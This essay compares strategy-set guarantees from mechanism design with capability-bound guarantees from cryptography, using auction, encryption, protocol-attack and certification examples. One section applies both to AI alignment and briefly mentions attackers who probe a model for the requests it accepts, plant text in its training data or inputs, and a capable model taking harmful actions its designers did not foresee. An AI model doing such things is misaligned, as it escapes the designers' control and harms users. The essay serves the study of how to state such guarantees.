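# Attackers Defined by Capability and Players Defined by Allowed Moves: Two Ways to State a Safety Guarantee

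## What is the difference between listing an attacker's moves and limiting an attacker's means?

Cryptography and mechanism design both study how to build systems that still work when some of their users try to cheat. Cryptography, a branch of computer science, deals with keeping information secret and unaltered while somebody tries to read or change it. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, deals with writing rules for systems such as auctions and elections so that people who care only about their own interests still produce the result the designer wanted. Researchers in both fields prove theorems about what a cheat cannot achieve, but they make different assumptions about the cheat. That difference matters to anyone who hopes to prove something similar about an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

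### One auction, two promises

Suppose a seller offers a painting to two bidders, Ann and Ben. It is worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Ben, and neither knows the other's figure. Each submits one number in a sealed envelope. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and a random draw breaks ties. Economists call this a second-price sealed-bid auction, or a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey. If both bid what the painting is worth to them, Ann gets it for 8 and gains 2, while Ben pays nothing and gains nothing.

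The first promise about this auction is that a bidder can't do better than to bid their true value. If Ann lowers her bid to 9, she still wins and pays the same, because her bid does not set her price. If she bids 7, she loses the painting and her gain of 2. Ben could win by bidding 11, but he would pay 10 for something worth 8 to him. Brown University's course notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) prove the general case. Let v be a bidder's value and p the highest bid from anyone else. Leaving ties aside, any bid above p earns v − p and any bid below p earns zero. So the bidder wants to win when v is greater than p and lose when it is smaller. Bidding v does exactly this, and the bidder never needs to know p. A bid that is best whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each player does best by behaving as the designer intends.

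The second promise is that no one with limited computing power can read a sealed bid. Naor, Pinkas and Sumner, in *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design*, explain why a bidder might want this. You bid $1,000 in an online second-price auction, and the auctioneer tells you that you won and that the next highest bid was $999. An auctioneer who could see your bid before the close could have invented the $999 bid. Hiding bids until the close is not enough, because the auctioneer could still remember your $1,000 and set a minimum price of $999 when selling a second copy of the item the next day.

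Online, encryption replaces the envelope, and we need a number to measure how well it stops an attacker from reading a bid. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) defined one for encryption with a shared secret key in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*. They used a contest that cryptographers call a security game. An attacker submits pairs of messages and gets back an encryption of one message from each pair, either always the left-hand one or always the right-hand one, and then guesses which. The two messages in a pair must have equal length, so our auction would have to write Ben's bid as 08. The attacker's *advantage* is the probability of guessing "right" when the right-hand messages were encrypted, minus the probability of guessing "right" when the left-hand ones were. An attacker who flips a coin has an advantage of 0, and one who can read the messages perfectly has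 an advantage of 1. An attacker who guesses "right" 51 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second has an advantage of 0.01.

Bellare and colleagues take the maximum advantage over all attackers who stay within a given running time and number of queries, rather than computing the advantage of one particular attack. The scheme is good if that maximum is tiny. The maximum also covers attacks within these limits that nobody has thought of yet.

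### The two forms side by side

| | Truthful bidding | Sealed bids |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | No bid beats the true value | No one with limited computing power can read a sealed bid |
| Its general form | For every strategy in the set S, the player gains no more than by the intended strategy | For every algorithm that runs in time t and makes q queries through interface O, the advantage is at most ε |
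| What the designer has to write down | The moves | The time, the queries and the channels |
| What stays open | How much the player can compute | What the attacker does |

S is the *strategy set*, the list of moves or plans that a game allows a player. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, define a game by its players, a set of actions for each of them, and the payoffs. They define equilibrium as the condition that no player gains by switching alone to any other action in their set. The list can be infinite, as Ann's is, because she can write any number she likes. But paying Ben to stay at home is not a number, so it is outside S and the theorem does not cover it. Hurwicz (2007), in the Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, describes a mechanism as a domain of strategies and a rule that turns choices into outcomes, and separates the legal game from the "true" game,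 in which players may also break the rules.

The limits on t and q are a *capability bound*, a limit on an attacker's or agent's resources (time, queries, knowledge, access) but not on its strategy. The term is unrelated to the "capability" tokens of operating systems. Bellare and colleagues count time and queries separately because an attacker can usually run computations on its own machine more easily than it can get a victim to encrypt messages. Other cryptographers state the bound less concretely. They allow the attacker any running time that grows as a fixed power of the key length, however large the power, while limiting honest users to a small power stated in advance.

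O is the *interface*, the channels through which an attacker in the model can act on the system and observe it. Cryptographers call these channels oracles. The contest above has one, a box that takes pairs of messages and returns encryptions.

Each approach allows what the other restricts. Dodis and Rabin note that game theorists usually put no limit on a player's computing, whereas cryptographers usually consider only efficient deviations. In theory, then, Ann may spend a billion years deciding which number to write, but she must write a number. Someone attacking her envelope may try any method, but has limited computing time.

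The two promises also treat motive differently. Suppose Ben guesses that Ann will bid about 10, and bids 9 out of spite. He still loses and pays nothing, but Ann's price goes up by 1. The theorem about truthful bidding still holds, because it rules out only a gain for Ben. Game theorists assume that players want to maximise their payoff. Cryptographers assume, as Dodis and Rabin put it, that some parties may be malicious in ways that make no sense for them, and the protocol has to withstand those parties too.

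### Why cryptographers leave the strategy open

Oded Goldreich, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, gave the standard defence of the capability bound in the preface to *Foundations of Cryptography* (2001) and repeated it almost word for word in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (2019). The attacker starts work after the designer has finished the system, and can therefore study the design, push its surroundings into states the designer considered untypical, and choose an attack the designer did not envision. Countermeasures against specific attacks stop attacks that a sensible opponent would avoid anyway. Goldreich (2019) concludes that it makes little sense to assume anything about the attacker's strategy, and that a designer can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computational abilities.

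He applies the same thinking to what counts as a break. In his view, listing every undesired situation is infeasible and invites mistakes, so the designer should instead describe an imaginary ideal and require the real system to match it. For the auction, Naor and colleagues imagine a perfectly trusted person who collects the bids, works out the result and announces it. Their protocol must reveal no more than that person would, so they do not need to list the ways a bid could leak.

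The point about order of play seems right, and it applies outside cryptography too, since an auction designer also publishes the rules before the bidders arrive. The word "only" is harder to accept, because a limit on computing power is also an assumption about the attacker. Its appeal is that nobody can get a bigger computer just by being clever. But someone clever might find a faster algorithm, and Goldreich acknowledges that no one can currently prove that the necessary hard problems exist. He offers instead the combined beliefs of hundreds or thousands of researchers. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes go further, arguing that theorems of this type often have limited relevance to cryptography, a claim Goldreich (2006) rejected as "utterly wrong".

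### The list inside the capability bound

The capability bound still depends on a list, because the interface O is a list of channels. *The Basics of Provable Security*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, states the assumption that information gets in and out of the system only through the stated interface. With real software, an attacker may also look into the computer's memory or measure how long it takes to answer, and a theorem whose interface omits response times doesn't cover an attacker who measures them. In the chapter's words, "You can't reason about information that your definition has no way of expressing." To cover timing, a designer has to think of it, add it to O, and try to prove the theorem again.

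Cryptographers know this, and some have spent years lengthening the list. A Columbia University project that ran from 2004 to 2011, summarized on the grant database Grantome, challenged the classical assumption that an attacker has no access to the secret keys. The researchers studied attackers who read part of a key or alter it by physically interfering with the device that stores it. Like Goldreich, they reason that nobody can predict everything an attacker will do, but they apply this to the attacker's access as well as to strategy.

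The secrecy of the bids in the protocol of Naor and colleagues depends on access in this way. The protocol splits the work between the auctioneer and a second organisation, the auction issuer, which prepares the program that computes the result. Neither can learn the bids alone, but they could do so by sharing information with each other, without any extra computing power. Naor and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the two do not collude.

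Some channels don't involve reading bids. In auctions on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, bidders can post commitments, which are scrambled bids that nobody else can read until the bidder opens them after the deadline. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) describes how the participant who assembles the next batch of entries can still leave out selected bids as the deadline arrives. Suppose that participant drops Ben's bid and the seller set no minimum price. Ann wins and pays nothing, because there is no second bid to set the price. The seller is 8 short, even though nobody read a sealed bid and no bidder could have done better by bidding a different amount.

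One of the standard definitions even bans a move outright. In a stronger version of their contest, Bellare and colleagues let the attacker ask for decryptions too, but forbid it to ask for the decryption of the messages it is supposed to be guessing about. The ban is necessary because every attacker would otherwise win trivially, but it is still a rule about moves in a definition that otherwise does not restrict strategy.

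One can write the sealed-bid promise in the same form as the truthful-bidding one by letting S be the set of all algorithms that run in time t and make q queries through O. The two forms therefore differ in degree and in what the designer must assume. A designer who specifies a strategy set has to foresee what players will do, while one who bounds capability has to foresee the channels an attacker can use and the resources available, but not how the attacker will use them. This is a real advantage because there are usually far fewer channels than things someone might do with them. But a missing channel damages a proof about encryption as much as a missing move damages a proof about an auction.

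### What an alignment guarantee would be

An *alignment guarantee* is a claim, with stated assumptions, that an AI system will behave as its designers intend. Someone could try to state it with a strategy set, claiming that the system will choose an intended action from a given list. They could also try to use a capability bound, claiming that nothing unacceptable will happen whatever the system does, as long as it has no more than a given amount of time and a given number of actions through specified channels.

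The strategy-set version is hard to apply to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by repeatedly calling tools such as a web browser or a file system. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app is a fixed program with a fairly narrow purpose, so its developer can declare in advance which permissions it needs, and others can check the code against that declaration. An agent has no fixed program to check, because it chooses its actions as it goes, based on a request in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 at GitLab, a site where programmers manage projects. The right policy lets the agent open that page and write in the comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different policy,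 and by then it may also have read text that strangers wrote.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do the bad thing gives only a statistical assurance, one that holds with a probability depending on the inputs and the context. If a model refuses improper requests 99 percent of the time, an attacker will look for the 1 percent it accepts. Goldreich's objection applies here too, because the 99 percent was measured on inputs somebody tested, and the attacker can choose others.

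A capability bound doesn't require listing the agent's actions, but somebody still has to define the interface, and Christodorescu and colleagues find that hard for agents too. A rule about individual clicks and keystrokes is brittle because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer, while a rule about broad intentions may have nothing concrete to apply to.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, come closest to applying the cryptographic form of guarantee to AI. They require a system to behave as expected when nobody interferes, and not to misbehave when it meets an attacker who may use any strategy within a computational limit. They describe the attacker's access as a set of switches, such as whether the attacker can see the model's internals, slip text into its training data or choose its prompts.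 They use a yes-or-no test on the system's output to judge whether it behaved as expected. They grant that no algorithm can define which answers are correct or useful for a general-purpose system, so their theorems take the test as given.

Their attacker, though, is always someone other than the model. When a model does harm with no outsider interfering, Villa and colleagues class that as a problem of safety, not security, and trace it to the model's own "inabilities". An alignment guarantee must also cover a capable model that finds an action its designers did not foresee and would not have wanted. A cryptographic version of that guarantee would have to put the model itself in the attacker's place in the formula. That would remove the need to predict the model's moves, but it would require knowing how much the model can compute, what it knows and every channel through which it can act.

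## How does cryptography define an attacker?

Cryptographers describe an attacker by its power (what it can compute), its access (what it can observe and interact with) and its goal (what counts as success). The course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* treats these three separately. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* counts access as part of power and calls a scheme secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The word "secure" therefore has a definite meaning only once the power and the break are specified.

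### What counts as a break

The goal is harder to define than it looks. Katz and Lindell report that students who try to define secure encryption usually get it wrong several times. They first require that no attacker can find the key, but a scheme that doesn't use its key and sends the message unencrypted meets that requirement. Next they require that no attacker can find the whole message. A scheme that reveals 90 percent of an employment contract still passes, even if that 90 percent includes the salary. If they require that no attacker can find any single character, the scheme may still leak whether the salary is above $100,000. Cryptographers settled on requiring that no attacker can use the encrypted message, called the ciphertext, to compute any function of the original message other than its length.

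Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali made this idea precise in 1982 under the name semantic security. Rogaway (2004) recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that, before then, the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to break it. Semantic security is awkward to use in proofs, so cryptographers usually work with the equivalent left-or-right game. An attacker who could tell from a ciphertext whether a bid was odd or even could win this game by submitting one odd and one even bid and seeing which came back encrypted.

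### Playing the chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers call the left-or-right contest from the sealed-bid example a chosen-plaintext game, because the attacker picks the messages. In the version in *Symmetric Encryption*, a lecture-notes chapter by Bellare and Rogaway, the attacker may also choose each new pair based on earlier answers. The referee holds the secret key and encrypts the messages. The advantage of an attacker A, written Adv(A), is the difference between how often it guesses "right" in the right-hand case and how often it does so in the left-hand case.

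Suppose an auction site uses a scheme that always encrypts the same bid to the same ciphertext. The attacker submits the pair (08, 10) and keeps the ciphertext it receives. Then it submits (10, 10), which must return an encryption of 10. If the two ciphertexts match, the referee is encrypting the right-hand messages, and if they differ, the left-hand ones. The attacker always guesses correctly, so its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, after two queries and almost no computing.

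This attack works however thoroughly the scheme scrambles each bid. Encryption therefore has to use fresh randomness every time, or keep a counter, so that two encryptions of the same message look different. Bellare and Rogaway give the example of a missile command centre that sends only "fire" or "don't fire". If each message always had the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper who saw one ciphertext followed by a missile launch could read every later order.

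If the referee tosses a coin to choose left or right, the advantage Adv(A) also equals 2 × Pr[A guesses correctly] − 1. An attacker who is right 75 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

### The same scheme against an attacker with more access

Counter mode is a widely used way to encrypt. It relies on a block cipher, a function that uses a secret key to scramble blocks of a fixed size. The best-known block cipher is AES, whose blocks are 128 bits long. The sender picks a random starting number r, applies the cipher to r + 1, r + 2 and so on, and gets a stream of random-looking bits. The sender then flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. The ciphertext is the result together with r. The recipient, who has the same key, recomputes the stream and flips the bits back.

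Counter mode withstands the chosen-plaintext game if the block cipher is good, but it fails once the attacker also has a decryption oracle, a box that decrypts any ciphertext except the ones the referee has returned. The attacker submits a block of all zeros as the left-hand message and all ones as the right-hand message. It flips every bit of the ciphertext it receives except those of r, then asks the box to decrypt the result. The request is allowed because the altered ciphertext is new. The box returns the original message with every bit flipped, so if the attacker gets all zeros, it knows the referee encrypted the ones. Its advantage is again 1, with one query to each oracle.

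The weakness would matter in the auction. Suppose Ann's bid of 10 travels in counter mode as the four-bit number 1010. Ben intercepts the ciphertext and flips its first bit. The auctioneer decrypts it to 0010, which is 2, and Ben, who bid 8, wins the painting for 2. Ben didn't have to read Ann's bid to do this, only guess that it was at least 8.

The attacker has the same computing power and the same goal in both games. The extra access alone makes counter mode insecure. Even the one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and hides the message from an attacker with unlimited computing power, fails against a decryption oracle for the same reason.

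Some definitions of security give the attacker a decryption device, though nobody would hand one out on purpose. To explain why, Bellare and Rogaway suggest an attacker who gains temporary use of the decrypting equipment, and they add that some key-agreement protocols effectively give attackers this access. Rogaway defends generous definitions on more pragmatic grounds. The standard definition for block ciphers lets the attacker request the encryption of any block, and in his view it was never meant to describe a real attacker. He defends it because AES seems to meet it, it makes proofs simple, and weaker definitions have not been shown to be effective for designing anything. This policy seems sensible where strong protection is easy to achieve, because overstating the attacker's access then does little harm.

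### A reduction in outline

Nobody has proved that AES is a good block cipher, but cryptographers can prove that counter mode adds almost no weakness of its own. They do this with a *reduction*, a proof that any successful attack on the system could be used to solve a problem assumed to be hard.

The hard problem here is another game, in which a player gets a box that either applies AES under a secret random key or answers each new input with fresh random bits, and must decide which it is doing. A *hardness assumption* is an unproved claim that no algorithm within given resources solves a certain problem. In this case, the assumption is that no program with a realistic amount of time and queries does much better than guessing.

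If a program A wins the chosen-plaintext game against counter mode, we can build a program B that plays the AES game using A as a component.

1. B tosses a coin to decide between left and right, and starts A.
2. Each time A submits a pair, B encrypts the chosen message in counter mode, but gets the stream of bits by sending the counter values to its box.
3. When A makes its guess, B compares the guess with the coin. If A is right, B outputs "AES". If A is wrong, B outputs "random".

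If the box contains AES, A is attacking counter mode. Suppose it guesses correctly 75 percent of the time, which is an advantage of 0.5. If the box returns random bits, B has masked every message with them, so A has nothing to learn and can be right only half the time. B therefore outputs "AES" 75 percent of the time when the box contains AES and 50 percent of the time when it returns random bits, an advantage of 0.25. B's advantage against AES is always half of A's advantage against counter mode, so ruling out such a B also rules out such an A.

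B also has to be nearly as fast as A, because a program that needed a trillion years to recognise AES would not contradict the assumption. B meets this requirement because it runs A once and does a little bookkeeping for each block.

The argument has one gap. The starting numbers are random, so two messages may by chance use some of the same counter values, and then even a random box masks both with the same bits. O'Neill, in *Lecture 6*, slides for a course on codes and ciphers, gives the bound with this possibility included:

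Adv(A) ≤ 2 × Adv(B) + σ²/2ⁿ

Here σ is the total number of blocks that the attacker gets encrypted and n is the block length in bits.

Other reductions rest on assumptions from number theory. Herzog (2004), in *Computational Soundness for Standard Assumptions of Formal Cryptography*, sketches one for ElGamal encryption, which hides a message m by multiplying it by gᵃᵇ while g, gᵃ and gᵇ are public. The reduction assumes that nobody can efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random element h of the same group of numbers. B receives either gᵃᵇ or h, multiplies m by it, and passes the product to A. If B received gᵃᵇ, A sees a real encryption of m, but if B received h, the product is random and gives A no information about m.

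### How much security, in numbers

The last term in the bound for counter mode is a birthday term, named after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a room share a birthday. The chance of a coincidence grows with the number of pairs, and so with the square of the number of blocks. For AES, n is 128. Someone who encrypts 2⁴⁰ blocks, about 17.6 terabytes, gets

(2⁴⁰)²/2¹²⁸ = 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸,

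or about one chance in 281 trillion. The AES term comes on top. Bellare and Rogaway consider it consistent with what is known about AES to assume that an attacker with q queries has an advantage of at most q²/2¹²⁸ against it. That adds twice 2⁻⁴⁸, for a total of roughly one in 94 trillion.

At 2⁶⁴ blocks, about 295 exabytes, the birthday term reaches 1 and the bound becomes useless. O'Neill describes an attack that matches the bound, so no proof could do much better. The attacker requests encryptions of one-block messages until two of them start from the same random number. Those two ciphertexts are equal exactly when the messages are equal, which the attacker was not supposed to learn. This takes about 2⁶⁴ messages, however strong the cipher is. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, such as the older DES, the birthday term reaches 1 after only 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes, so the designer needs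 to know the actual limit.

Cryptographers call this style *concrete security*. The older *asymptotic* style allows the attacker any running time up to a fixed power of the key length n, known as polynomial time. An attacker's advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it stays below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has negligible advantage.

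This definition is weak because it only restricts the attacker's advantage "eventually". An advantage that equals 1 for every key shorter than 10,000 bits and 2⁻ⁿ for longer ones is negligible by this definition, yet such a scheme would protect nobody who uses 256-bit keys. The definition also does not apply directly to AES. AES keys have a maximum length, so, as *Formal Models for Cryptography* points out, trying every key takes "constant time" and would count as efficient.

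Asymptotic definitions have the advantage of giving a yes-or-no answer, while concrete ones give only a bound and leave the user to decide whether it is small enough. Rogaway, who popularised the concrete style with Bellare and so is not neutral, argues that the asymptotic style drove practitioners away and encouraged less relevant theory. He also concedes that, with a little experience, one can extract the concrete bound from most asymptotic proofs. The choice of style matters more when nobody extracts that bound and the reader is told only that a scheme is "secure".

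### Why the proof covers attacks nobody has thought of

In the reduction, B only passes messages to A and receives A's guess, so it would work the same way if A used statistics, a flaw in the design of counter mode, or mathematics that does not exist yet. The theorem therefore begins "for every algorithm A", which includes any attack that someone invents in twenty years. Goldreich refused to assume anything about an attacker's strategy, and Katz and Lindell call this rule the arbitrary adversary principle.

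The definition of an attacker includes programs that nobody knows how to write. Bellare and Rogaway count the length of the attacker's program as part of its running time, so a program that contains an enormous table of ready-made answers also has a long running time.

But we also assume something about every algorithm within certain limits, which is that none can tell AES from random bits. The evidence for this hardness assumption is that many people have tried and failed. So the reduction shows that any unknown attack on counter mode, beyond the birthday attack, would also be an attack on AES, but it does not rule out unknown attacks.

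Katz and Lindell give reasons to base a proof on assumptions about small parts of a scheme, even though a designer could always assume that the whole scheme is secure and write a one-line proof. A simple assumption is easier to study and to refute, and one that has survived years of testing deserves more trust than one that a designer invented for a particular scheme. Many schemes can also share an assumption, which lets experts concentrate on a few problems. If a block cipher turns out to be insecure, the designer can replace it with another and keep the proof.

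No one can yet prove without assumptions that a practical scheme that reuses a short key is secure, because the proof would also show that P does not equal NP, which remains unproven. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A key is easy to check by testing whether it correctly decrypts a few sample messages, so if P equaled NP, keys would also be easy to find and no such scheme would be secure. The one-time pad is an exception because it never reuses its key.

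The guarantee also holds only if the attacker is limited to the interface that the definition assumes. Katz and Lindell mention that attackers broke encryption schemes with sound security proofs by measuring how much electricity the smart cards running them used.

### An attacker who carries every message but has a list of moves

The definitions so far leave the attacker's strategy open but narrowly limit its access. The Dolev–Yao model, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, does nearly the reverse. Researchers use it to analyse protocols, which are exchanges of messages that let a browser and a bank, for example, establish who they are talking to.

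In this model the attacker is the network. Every message goes through its hands, and it can record, delete, replay, reroute and reorder messages as it likes. It may also take part under its own name. But messages are symbols rather than strings of bits, and Herzog lists only four ways to make a new message from old ones:

- decrypt a message with a private key that the attacker knows
- encrypt a message with anybody's public key
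- join two messages into one
- split a joined message into its parts

The closure of the attacker's knowledge is everything the attacker can produce by repeating these operations. The model's central assumption is that the attacker can send only what is in this closure.

An attacker with only four moves can still do damage. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two parties prove their identities by exchanging nonces, random numbers that nobody has used before. Ann sends the bank her name and a nonce, N₁, encrypted with the bank's public key. The bank returns N₁ and a second nonce, N₂, encrypted with Ann's public key. Ann then sends N₂ back, encrypted with the bank's public key. Only the bank could have decrypted Ann's first message and only Ann could have decrypted the reply, so each should now be sure of the other's identity.

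Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found an attack. Suppose Ann runs the protocol with a dishonest shop.

1. Ann sends the shop her name and N₁, encrypted for the shop.
2. The shop decrypts this, encrypts it again for Ann's bank, and sends it on as if it came from Ann.
3. The bank replies with N₁ and N₂, encrypted for Ann. The shop cannot read the reply, so it forwards it to her.
4. Ann believes that N₂ came from the shop, and returns it encrypted for the shop.
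5. The shop decrypts N₂, encrypts it for the bank, and sends it. The bank now believes that it is talking to Ann, and the shop can empty her account.

The shop broke no encryption and used only moves on the list. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding the sender's name to the second message. Ann would then see the bank's name where she expected the shop's, and stop.

Lowe also proved that the repaired protocol meets its goals in this model. He showed that any attack on a system with many honest users could be turned into an attack on a system with only two, then had a program search the smaller system exhaustively. Such a search is possible because the list of allowed moves is short. Herzog contrasts this kind of search with reductions, which researchers in 2004 still had to write by hand for each scheme.

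A real attacker can do things that are not on the list. Ben turned Ann's encrypted 10 into an encrypted 2 by flipping a bit, which is not one of the four operations. A protocol could therefore pass a search like Lowe's and still fail when it is built with counter mode.

A line of research that includes work by Martín Abadi and Rogaway set out to justify the list. Herzog first translates the symbolic messages into strings of bits, using a real encryption scheme in place of the symbol for encryption. He then proves that if the scheme withstands attackers with a decryption oracle, an efficient program that receives a set of these messages has only a negligible probability of producing anything outside their closure. The attacker may flip bits or try anything else, but it will almost certainly fail to produce a valid message beyond those the four moves can produce. Counter mode does not withstand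 attackers with a decryption oracle, which fits what happened to Ann's bid.

The result excludes key cycles, in which one key encrypts a second key and the second encrypts the first, although Herzog notes that the protocols people analyse this way normally avoid them. It is asymptotic, so it gives no figure such as 2⁻⁴⁸. It also covers only the operations on the list, so Herzog needed further definitions and another proof to add Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a method by which two parties establish a shared secret in public.

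Still, it turns a doubtful assumption of the original model, that the attacker has only these four moves, into a theorem about every efficient attacker, provided the encryption is strong enough. The designer can work with a short list of moves, and a capability bound explains why the list omits nothing that matters. Few lists of moves have this kind of justification. It was possible here because the missing moves all had to pass through one component, the encryption, whose security cryptographers could define and study separately.

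### Rating attackers without a proof

Most products are too complicated for any of these theorems to cover. Governments and companies certify many of them under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. Its manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), describes attackers by their "attack potential", a score totaled from points for five factors.

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
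|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (secrets that only a few people know) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (a month or more of access, or at least 100 samples) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) |

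Attacks that score up to 9 require "Basic" potential, 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High". An attack scores 21 if it takes an expert (6) a month (4) and requires restricted documents (3), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4). If it works against a product whose maker claimed resistance to High attackers, the product fails the evaluation.

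The manual gives the example of a terminal that requires a number of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 3456. In the worst case, the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, minus 14 runs, or 5,026. Without the restrictions there would be 10,000, so rules meant to strengthen the numbers remove about half of them. The terminal locks after six failures but clears the count after five minutes, so an attacker can try 60 numbers an hour and will need about 42 hours on average. The attack scores 1 point for time and none for anything else, because a layman can carry it out with standard equipment and public information, and nobody controls access to the terminals. This puts it well inside the Basic range.

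Like t and q, this bounds the attacker's capability. The manual does not constrain the attack method, and its factors include knowledge and opportunity, which the encryption games either fix in advance or reduce to a count of queries. The manual treats motivation as part of attack potential but describes it as hard to turn into a probability or a price, so the points table measures only the attacker's means.

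Unlike a theorem, the rating depends on which attacks the evaluators find. They list attack scenarios, score each one, and test some of them. "Resistant to Moderate attackers" therefore means that they found no working attack that scored below 20. The rating doesn't account for attacks they missed, whereas the bound in the counter-mode proof holds for every algorithm, including those that nobody has found. The point values are also a convention. The manual calls them "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them.

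A rating covers much that proofs leave out, including tampering, misleading instructions and leaks through timing or power use, but it doesn't cover weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms themselves. An encrypted product may therefore need both a rating for the device and a proof for the scheme inside it.

Scores also depend heavily on the kind of product. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) sets out the separate interpretation that the EU's certification scheme uses for smart cards. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, slides from an industry body for secure devices, O'Donoghue (2026) complains that evaluators apply the smart-card method where it was never meant to be used. The method concentrates on physical attacks, but remote attacks are the greater threat to owners of connected devices. It also hardly considers attacks that have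 several parts. O'Donoghue describes one that chained four vulnerabilities in the protected area of Qualcomm phone chips. Finding each would earn only 6 to 8 points, but together they gave the attacker control of the protected system's core.

O'Donoghue lists "Agentic AI" as a new topic under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. The manual already covers tools that let a layman do an expert's work, and under its rules evaluators who reuse an old result should check whether new technology has made known attacks easier. Suppose an AI agent could carry out the 21-point attack described above in a day for someone with no expertise. The score would lose 6 points for expertise and 4 for time, falling from 21 (High) to 11 (Enhanced-Basic), even though the product was the same.

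## What does mechanism design assume about the moves a player can make?

A Common Criteria evaluator scores how much time, skill and equipment an attack takes. Economists who design auctions and voting systems usually leave skill out and start from a list of what each player may do. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this theory. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, defines a mechanism for n people as a function

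g: S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → A

Here Sᵢ is the strategy set of person i, and A is the set of possible outcomes. The outcome function g gives one outcome for each combination of strategies. The designer can change the rules but not people's preferences, which are not part of the mechanism.

In Maskin's example, an energy authority must pick gas, oil, coal or nuclear power for two consumers, Alice and Bob. They know how much they care about the future, but the authority does not. If they care little, Alice ranks the options gas, oil, coal, nuclear and Bob ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas, so oil is the best compromise. If they care a lot, Alice's order is nuclear, gas, coal, oil and Bob's is oil, gas, coal, nuclear, so the best compromise is gas. Asking them doesn't help. Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so each would give the same answer whatever the truth.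 Maskin's authority instead lets Alice choose a row and Bob a column:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

If Alice and Bob care little about the future, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice picks. Alice then prefers Top, and they get oil. If they care a lot, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob picks. Bob then prefers Right, and they get gas. In both cases the authority gets the outcome it wanted without learning how much they care about the future.

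Both results are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person gains by switching alone to another strategy in their set. But when they end up with gas, Bob would rather have oil, and he could get it by paying Alice to choose Top while he chooses Left. His strategy set contains only Left and Right, so the analysis does not include the bribe.

### Where the truthful-bidding proof uses the list

The proof that truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price auction has three steps, even when ties are included. As before, v is the bidder's value, here Ann's, and p is the highest bid from anyone else.

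1. Any alternative to bidding v is some other number b, zero or more.
2. Changing her own number leaves p as it was.
3. Any bid therefore earns v − p if it wins and 0 if it loses, and bidding v always earns the larger of the two. A tie doesn't change this, because the random draw only picks one of the same two amounts.

Step 1 introduces the strategy set, and step 2 depends on it. Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) define a dominant strategy as one that does at least as well as "all possible deviations". Earlier in the notes, each bidder submits a bid of zero or more, so "possible" means possible within the rules. Brown University's proof relies on graphs of a bidder's gain against the bid, where each move the bidder can make is a point on the horizontal axis.

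Step 2 fails if Ann can tamper with Ben's envelope, because she gains a unit of profit for every unit she takes off p. The auction removes her reason to misstate her own bid by making her price depend on Ben's, but this also gives her a reason to interfere with his bid.

### The revelation principle

In a direct mechanism, a player's only move is to report their type, the private information the designer lacks, such as what the painting is worth to them. According to the *revelation principle*, if any mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome with everyone telling the truth.

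The proof in Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) builds the direct mechanism. Let M be any mechanism, and let sᵢ(tᵢ) be the strategy that player i uses in equilibrium when their type is tᵢ. The new mechanism, M*, works as follows:

1. It collects a reported type from every player.
2. It works out each player's equilibrium strategy for that type and plays it in M on the player's behalf.
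3. It returns whatever outcome M produces.

Suppose player i reports a false type t′ to M*, which then plays sᵢ(t′) for them. They could have played sᵢ(t′) themselves in M, and it would not have helped, because sᵢ(tᵢ) was already their best choice in Sᵢ. So lying to M* doesn't help either. This argument depends on the strategy set because it assumes that sᵢ(tᵢ) is the best choice within Sᵢ.

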